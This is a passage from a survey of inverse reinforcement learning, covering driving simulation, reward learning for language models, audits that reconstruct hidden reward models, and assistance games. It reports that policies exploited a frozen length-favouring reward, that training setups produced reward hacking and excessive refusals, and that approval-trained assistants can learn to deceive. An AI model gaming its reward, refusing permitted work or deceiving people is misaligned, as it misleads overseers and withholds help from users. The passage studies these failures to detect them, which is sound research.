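Driving a car is harder to model than choosing a route, because other road users react and the outcome of a manoeuvre is uncertain. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) uses adversarial IRL to train simulated vehicles and pedestrians on recorded traffic. During training, the method adjusts the discriminator's reward towards an average that the designers choose. This suits the goal of producing realistic traffic for testing other vehicles, but realistic traffic is again evidence of good imitation, not of a correct reward.

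*IRL-VLA* (2025) uses the term "inverse reinforcement learning" more loosely, for the reward model used to train its driving policy. The model learns to predict a car's scores on measures that people designed, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, and takes their weighted sum. It replaces a slow simulator with a fast approximation, but the designers still decide what counts as good driving.

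## Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this process as an MDP that lacks only a reward. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt. The action is the next token, and the policy is the model, which gives every possible token a probability. The transition appends the chosen token to the text, so picking "is" after "The color of the sky" leads to the state "The color of the sky is". The task ends when the model picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. With a discount factor of 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as a correct answer of 300. A lower factor favours shorter answers.

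### Known transitions, unknown features

Text generation satisfies several standard assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning better than most environments do. The transitions are known and deterministic, a transcript contains every state and action exactly, and the learner can restart from any point in a text. The rule for appending tokens also never changes, but the prompts can change, and so can the model that somebody trains on the learned reward.

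These advantages apply to single replies. In a conversation, or when a model uses tools, the next state includes an answer from a person or a program, which the learner cannot predict with certainty.

The main difficulty is the number of states. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so a learner will hardly ever see the same long text twice. There is also no agreed list of features. Time and distance explain much of how people choose a route, but nobody has a comparable list for a good essay.

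The reward is also only partially identifiable, as in any single environment. Without discounting, giving one point for the token "is" leads to the same behaviour as giving that point for whichever token comes next. Under the maximum-entropy model, behaviour can therefore determine the total reward of each finished reply, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how that total is divided among the tokens. AIRL's remedy of making the reward depend only on the state does not help, because the state contains every past action. Many studies avoid the problem by treating the whole reply as a single action.

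### Training a model from demonstrations

Next-token prediction, the usual way to train a language model on example answers, is behaviour cloning. It raises the probability of each token in the example given the tokens before it. During training, the model always continues the example text, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike any of the examples.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted IQ-Learn to this problem. Their method minimises the following quantity, averaged over the tokens in the demonstrations:

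−log π(a | s) + λ·[log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ·V(s′)]²

The first term is the ordinary loss for next-token prediction. In the second term, V is the soft value from the maximum-entropy model. By the equations of soft value iteration, the bracket equals, up to a scale factor, the reward that the policy and the values imply for the token. The penalty keeps these implied rewards small and links each token's probability to the value of the text that follows. With λ = 0, the method is next-token prediction.

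The method needs no extra network for V. A language model computes a score for every token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat these scores as soft Q-values, which also determine V, although next-token prediction alone does not constrain V.

The experiments used T5 and PaLM 2 models, with between 250 million and 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on summarising, school mathematics and translation. Compared with next-token prediction, the inverse reinforcement learning objective produced slightly higher task scores, more varied answers and less overfitting when there were few examples. For the largest T5 model, each update took 31% longer.

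The method can learn from the fixed examples alone. When the researchers also trained the smallest T5 model on text it had generated, its mathematics scores hardly improved, although its answers became more varied. They suggest this is because a model cannot delete a token it has generated, so learning to recover from mistakes helps it little.

Nobody knows the true reward behind these examples, so Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the learned reward with the usual score for each task. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the answers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was up to 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics. They attribute the low figure for mathematics to scoring based only on the final number. The summary score measures word overlap with a reference summary, so even a correlation of 0.65 does not show that the learned reward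 captures what makes a summary good.

Wulfmeier and colleagues found GAIL very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2, but later work has made training against a critic more reliable. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and gives an answer, and the critic compares that answer with the expert's and either tries to identify the expert's or declares a tie. A critic that sees only one answer at a time has to guess once the policy matches the expert, which makes training unstable.

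On Countdown, a number puzzle, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 13.7 percentage points higher than the best other method that had no program to check answers, and came close to a model trained with one. Models with 7 billion parameters gained 8.2 points on harder mathematics and 19.1 points in win rate against expert poems, as judged by GPT-5. These results measure imitation. The critic only compares pairs of answers, so it gives individual answers no score that someone could inspect.

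*rePIRL* (2026) uses IRL to learn rewards for the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, because frequent rewards can speed up training. Demonstrations do not determine how the reward is divided among tokens, so it is better to judge these rewards by the policies they produce than to read them as a record of what the expert valued at each step.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) instead use a reward that people can interpret. Their method, PARED, describes each reply with eight numbers: its length, its mix of topics, and helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model. A simple classifier learns to tell the expert's replies from the policy's, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to a reply being the expert's. Although the title refers to imitating humans, the expert's replies came from GPT-5.1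 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

The main test used 4,000 GPT-5.1 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, to train a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. A judge preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's in 79.0% of decided comparisons after ordinary fine-tuning, and in 85.8% after further training with PARED.

That result required refitting the reward throughout training. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the reward once and then froze it, the average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens and the win rate fell to 58.1%. The classifier had learned to favor longer replies because the expert's were longer than the policy's, so the policy could raise its reward by writing more. By the end of training, the frozen reward usually scored the policy's replies above the expert's.

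Without the length feature, a frozen reward reached 83.7%, almost as good as a refitted one. A fixed reward could therefore withstand further training, but only after the designers removed a feature that the policy could exploit. The failure with that feature was one of robustness, even though the environment stayed the same, because training moved the policy away from the replies the classifier was trained on.

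### Reconstructing a model's objective

The second use of IRL treats a trained language model as the expert. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons which replies people prefer. Outsiders usually cannot see this reward model, but reconstructing the reward with IRL could show whether training rewarded something unintended, such as longer replies.

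This is a favourable case for IRL. Researchers can train the expert themselves and hide the reward from the learner, which lets them check the result. They can also collect as many replies as they like from the model before and after training. The behavioural model is approximately right, too, because the usual training method maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best policy for this objective is

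π_after(reply | prompt) = π_before(reply | prompt)·exp(R / β) / Z(prompt)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

R = β·log[π_after(reply | prompt) / π_before(reply | prompt)] + a constant for the prompt

Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, and training changes their probabilities from 50% each to 90% and 10%. With β = 1, the first reply's reward is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. Real training doesn't reach the best policy, so the formula is only approximate.

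### Toxicity as the hidden reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. The hidden reward came from a toxicity classifier. They used a maximum-margin method to fit a linear reward on the original model's internal representations, so that non-toxic text scored higher than toxic text.

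The learned rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly, slightly better than the hidden reward did. The learner therefore found a good measure of toxicity but did not reconstruct the hidden reward exactly, because an exact copy would have made the same mistakes.

The researchers then trained the original models on the reconstructed rewards. The table gives the probability of a toxic continuation.

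| Model | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Trained on the hidden reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Trained on the reconstructed reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

The smaller model gives the more useful test, because even the hidden reward hardly changed the larger model. The learner also produced many rewards that classified text about equally well but gave it very different scores. Joselowitz and colleagues regard the variety as a strength, since each reward may reflect a different human preference, but it is a drawback for an auditor who wants to know which reward a developer used.

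In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this ambiguity by concentrating on the hardest comparisons. Their method finds pairs of replies that the current reward ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally. It then trains an additional part of the reward on these "failures", with a stricter requirement to separate the two replies in each pair. They used models with 135 million to 410 million parameters, and the hidden reward was again a toxicity classifier.

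The table gives results for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters. AUC is the chance that a non-toxic text gets a higher reward than a toxic one. The last column gives a STARC distance from the hidden reward, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | AUC | Distance from the hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, failures found from the learned reward | 0.922 | 0.822 |
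| Failure-aware, failures found from true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

The second method is the best at detecting toxicity but is further from the hidden reward than the standard method. (According to the paper's text, this kind of learner has the smallest distance, but the paper's table contradicts this.) One possible reason is that the hidden classifier scores some pairs almost equally, while the stricter requirement forces the learned reward to separate them. The third method recovers the reward better, but it needs labels that an outside auditor may not have.

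Patel and colleagues retrained a 360-million-parameter model using different rewards. About 6% of its outputs were toxic after training with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9% with a standard IRL reward and 4% with the hidden reward. They acknowledge that their reward is specific to detoxification and may miss broader preferences that the model learned.

### Broader objectives

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested a Bayesian learner on helpfulness as well as toxicity. The learner assumes a linear reward and keeps an approximate posterior over its weights. The hidden reward for helpfulness was a model that scores how helpful a reply is, a much broader quality than toxicity. The study covered models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and the table compares the two largest.

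| Hidden reward | Parameters | Pairs ranked correctly | AUC for single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1 billion | 75.2% | 0.83 |
| Toxicity | 8 billion | 77.3% | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness | 1 billion | 72.5% | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness | 8 billion | 72.9% | 0.70 |

The larger model made toxicity easier to recover but made little difference for helpfulness. This fits the 2022 claim that complex rewards are harder, but there are other possible explanations. Bou and colleagues themselves call a linear reward restrictive for complex behaviour. The replies in the toxicity experiments were also only about 20 tokens long, and if the helpfulness replies were as short, they left little room to be helpful.

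The learner received the data in five rounds, and its posterior narrowed with each one. Training a model on the average reward after the first round produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which contained no toxic words but made no sense. Training on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the hidden reward did, and the replies stayed fluent.

In another test, the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts. Uncertainty about the reward, measured by the posterior's width, identified the affected replies with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier. But a narrow posterior can still favour the wrong reward, as in the frozen mud example.

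In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) represent the reward with a neural network instead of a linear function. For each prompt, the network receives one reply from the trained model and several from the original model, and learns to score the trained model's reply highest. They tested the method in three settings known to produce reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. One encouraged long replies and another encouraged excessive refusals.

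The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the hidden ones. Models retrained on them performed about as well as the original trained models, winning between 48% and 52% of comparisons. These results are stronger evidence of reward recovery than the toxicity studies because they compare the reward scores directly and cover several kinds of objective. However, a reward model is an approximation of what people want, so even a perfect reconstruction would reproduce its mistakes.

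In an audit, the reconstructed reward is meant to copy the mistakes. Beigi and colleagues say they need only a reward that explains how training changed the model, not the exact original. They split the reconstructed reward into separate features and look for those that contribute unusually heavily to the scores of known examples of reward hacking. These features detected reward-hacking replies with a precision above 90%. Because the method needs examples of a flaw to find the responsible features, it is less suited to flaws that nobody has noticed.

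*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) prompts a language model to examine how another model's replies changed during training and to name the apparent objectives in words, such as "Minimize harmful content", rather than starting from a list of features. These descriptions are easy to read, but researchers must turn them into a score before testing whether training on them reproduces the model's behaviour.

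## Queries, comparisons and cooperation

Most of the learners described so far work with whatever demonstrations they receive. A learner that can interact with people can also ask an expert to show what to do in a particular situation, ask someone which of two outcomes is better, or work alongside a person who wants to be understood.

### Choosing where the expert starts

In active IRL, the learner chooses which demonstrations to request. In the active method described earlier, it chose between environments so that the reward would transfer. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) keeps to one environment and lets the learner choose the expert's starting state. The paper assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known α, and the learner keeps a posterior over rewards. The aim is a probably approximately correct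 (PAC) policy, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its value is within ε of the best achievable.

Some uncertainty about the reward does no harm to such a policy. Suppose that in one state the first action is worth either 5 or 7 and the second is worth 1. The learner already knows what to do there. In another state, two actions are each worth either 2 or 3, so a demonstration could change the learner's choice. An older rule, which looks for uncertainty about the expert's action probabilities, can pick the first state. Bajgar and colleagues' rule, PAC-EIG, picks the second. It works as follows:

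1. Draw many possible sets of Q-values from the posterior.
2. For each set, calculate how much the current policy's action loses in each state against every alternative. Label each loss as zero, small (below ε·(1 − γ)) or large.
3. Simulate the expert's trajectory from each possible starting state under each set.
4. Start the real expert in the state where the trajectory should reveal the most about the labels.

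A loss of ε·(1 − γ) at every step adds up to ε, so a policy without large losses meets the target.

The guarantee comes from counting information. If no policy meets the target yet, there is a state where the current policy may be making a serious mistake but may also be right. The expert would act differently in these two cases, so a demonstration there provides at least a certain minimum of information. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, which limits how often this can happen. With S states and A actions,

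expected number of demonstrations ≤ 4·ln 3·A³·(A − 1)⁴·S² / (δ·[1 − exp(−α·(1 − γ)·ε)]²)

Bajgar and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with an imperfect expert, but the bound is extremely loose. It is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations for a grid of 100 squares with four actions, α = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1.

The experiments needed far fewer queries. On random 10×10 grids with two possible starting squares, a variant of the rule that gives more weight to states the policy visits often met the target for ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 queries, each about a single state. However, the theorem covers the unweighted rule, which did only about as well as an older method. On 8×8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, the new rules roughly matched that older method and beat the others.

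Another test included a jail cell that the agent could never leave. The only earlier rule for requesting whole trajectories selects states where the expert's actions are hard to predict. Every action in the jail is equally good, so the expert acts at random there, and the rule kept selecting the jail indefinitely. PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

Choosing the starting state does not remove the ambiguity in the reward. The walker makes only one decision, at the fork, so no starting point on the two-route map can distinguish penalties of (1, 3) from (0, 1). Active IRL also still needs a model of the human. The learner uses the Boltzmann model both to interpret demonstrations and to choose which ones to request, so a wrong model can lead it to misinterpret demonstrations and to request them from unhelpful starting states.

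### Comparing two trajectories

Some tasks are hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. A person who cannot steer a robot arm with seven joints may still be able to judge which of two recorded movements looks better. Bajgar and colleagues note that these comparisons generally provide less information than demonstrations, but are useful when good demonstrations are hard to give.

The usual model of the answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If R(τ) is the total discounted reward of a trajectory τ, then

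P(the person prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = exp(α·R(τ₁)) / [exp(α·R(τ₁)) + exp(α·R(τ₂))]

This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options. If people answer the same question many times, the learner can work out α·[R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)]. How much this reveals about the reward depends on which trajectories the learner shows them. The table gives the predicted answers for two pairs of penalties (w1, w2), with α = 1.

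| Question | Difference in reward | Answer under (1, 3) | Answer under (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A or route B? | w2 − 2·w1 | 73% prefer B | 73% prefer B |
| A muddy step or a dry step? | w2 | 95% prefer the dry step | 73% prefer the dry step |
| Two dry steps or one? | w1 | 73% prefer one | 50% prefer one |

The learner gets no more information from comparing whole routes than from watching the walker, because potential shaping cancels in both cases. Comparing short clips that start or end in different places removes the ambiguity from shaping, because the shaping terms do not cancel. If all the clips are the same length, though, the learner still cannot detect a constant added to the reward for every step. It can find w2 from the question about mud, but it needs clips of different lengths to find w1.

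Clips also remove the ambiguity from redistributing reward over next states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that Boltzmann-rational demonstrations do not remove this ambiguity. But a clip shows the outcome that occurred, so people can judge each outcome separately. This helps when the reward has to transfer to an environment with different transition probabilities.

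Comparisons also leave the scale of the reward ambiguous if α is unknown, and they provide no information about events that none of the clips show. If people always choose the better clip, their answers only rank the clips, so all three questions in the table would have the same answers under (1, 3) and (1, 5).

Comparisons reduce the need to model how well people plan and act, but they require a model of how people judge. The formula assumes a person adds up the rewards within the clip. Someone who prefers a clip because it ends closer to home is also counting what will happen next, and the learner would mistake this for a reward within the clip. People can also misjudge what they see. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that assistants trained on human approval can learn to deceive, because people sometimes approve of unhelpful actions.

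### A game with a shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned reward learning into a game between a human and a robot. The 2022 survey on LessWrong calls this the most important version of IRL for safety. The game is a two-player MDP in which the players' actions together determine the probability of each next state. The reward function is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Both players know the probability of each starting state and each θ.

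Only the human sees θ, but both players receive the same reward. The robot therefore tries to satisfy the human's preferences rather than adopt them as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should make that person coffee, not want coffee itself. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so designers don't have to program teaching or learning as separate goals.

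Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that standard IRL is the robot's best response to a human who acts as an expert working alone would. But acting this way may not be the human's best response to a robot that uses IRL. In their example, the human makes two items, each either a paperclip worth θ or a staple worth 1 − θ, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Working alone, a human with θ = 0.49 would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

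More generally, making two staples gives a total reward of 92·(1 − θ), two paperclips 92·θ, and one of each 51. Making one of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert working alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The experiment used a grid whose reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features. A simulated human first steered the robot, which learned by maximum-entropy IRL. The robot then started from a random square and acted on its inferred reward. In one condition, the human simply collected as much reward as possible. In the other, the human chose the trajectory τ with the highest value of

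θ·φ(τ) − η·‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) is the trajectory's feature totals, φ_θ is the totals that the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ, and η sets the importance of teaching. In an example with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, while the teacher visited both.

Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, teaching led to better robot policies and more accurate estimates of the reward. On two measures of accuracy, the advantage was smaller with 10 features than with 3, so teaching may help less as rewards become more complex. These results also come from an ideal teacher, a simulated human that knew exactly how the robot learned.

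### Interpreting a teacher

The robot can do even better if it expects the human to teach. In a cooking game from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the human sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient. Waiting doesn't help prepare the meal, but picking up an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot about the recipe.

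*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human cannot correct a standard IRL robot. The human and the robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the wide shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of 0.2.

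If the human places a block at the side, the robot reasons that this is the only correct move for the wide shape but one of two correct moves for the tall shape. The probability of the wide shape rises to

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

This is still below one half, so the robot places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human places a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes the tall shape. A robot that expects teaching takes a block at the side as a signal for the wide shape, because someone who wanted the tall shape would have placed a block on top to make this clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result whenever the human can signal every goal without losing any reward.

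But the human might not be teaching. Someone who wants the tall shape and ignores the robot places the first block at the side half the time. When that happens, the standard robot would still complete the tall shape, while the robot designed to expect teaching would build the wrong one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that robots of the second kind may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people. They reply that these robots also respond more to what people do, which gives people more control. Cooperative IRL thus replaces the assumption that people act as if they were alone with an assumption about how they teach, which can also be wrong.

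### Building houses in Minecraft

Later papers usually call these games assistance games. Until recently, researchers had solved only small ones, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human sees a plan of a house, and the assistant must infer the plan from the human's actions while helping to build the house. The world is an 11×10×10 grid with ten types of block, including air, and over 20,000 possible actions. The reward is +1 for correctly placing or removing a block and −1 for doing so incorrectly.

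An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, hardly helped. The reward depends on what both players do, and an assistant without access to the plan makes many mistakes at first, so it learns to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, what the human will do next, how good the situation is and which actions are promising. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested both methods with the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

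Training also requires a simulated human who behaves realistically. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior, using recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. The table shows four of these models. Prediction error is the average log-loss on the actions of people building alone, so lower is better.

| Model of the human | Prediction error | House completed in five minutes |
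|---|---|---|
| PPO, approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 96% |
| AlphaZero, a planning method | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The first two models build much faster than people, and assistants trained with them performed worst when paired with other models. The approximately Boltzmann-rational model, the usual kind in IRL, was therefore poorly suited to training an assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the model that combines imitation and planning. With this simulated human, their assistant reduced the number of human building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an experienced human helper reduced it only to 241, but it had few recordings of that helper to learn from.

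Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order, without knowing which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. After a person removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero learned from the correction and removed others like them.

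This is good evidence that reward learning can work with an enormous number of possible goals and with real people. The rewards are less complex than that number suggests, because every house uses the same rule for scoring blocks. The researchers also trained the assistant on a collection of houses with known plans, so it had learned what houses usually look like. An assistant for a less well-defined task would need a similar source of knowledge about what people want.

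### Assistance games since AssistanceZero

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study how well two players can learn to cooperate over many rounds. Even with ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. Their algorithms avoid searching all the pairs and in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. The human's preferences can change from round to round, but the human has to follow a prescribed algorithm, which real people will not do.

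*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) applies assistance games to language models that receive ambiguous requests. Its method, REVOIR, prompts a language model to list several possible meanings of the request and judge how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden on the user.

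In a simulated kitchen, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers afterwards. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a different user model inside REVOIR from the one that simulated the users, which makes the test more realistic, but both were language models. The researchers have not yet tested the method with real users.

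*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a way to assist people without inferring their goals. The method trains a language model to write the predictable parts of a text or program and leave the important decisions to the person. It still requires a language model to predict what the person would have written.
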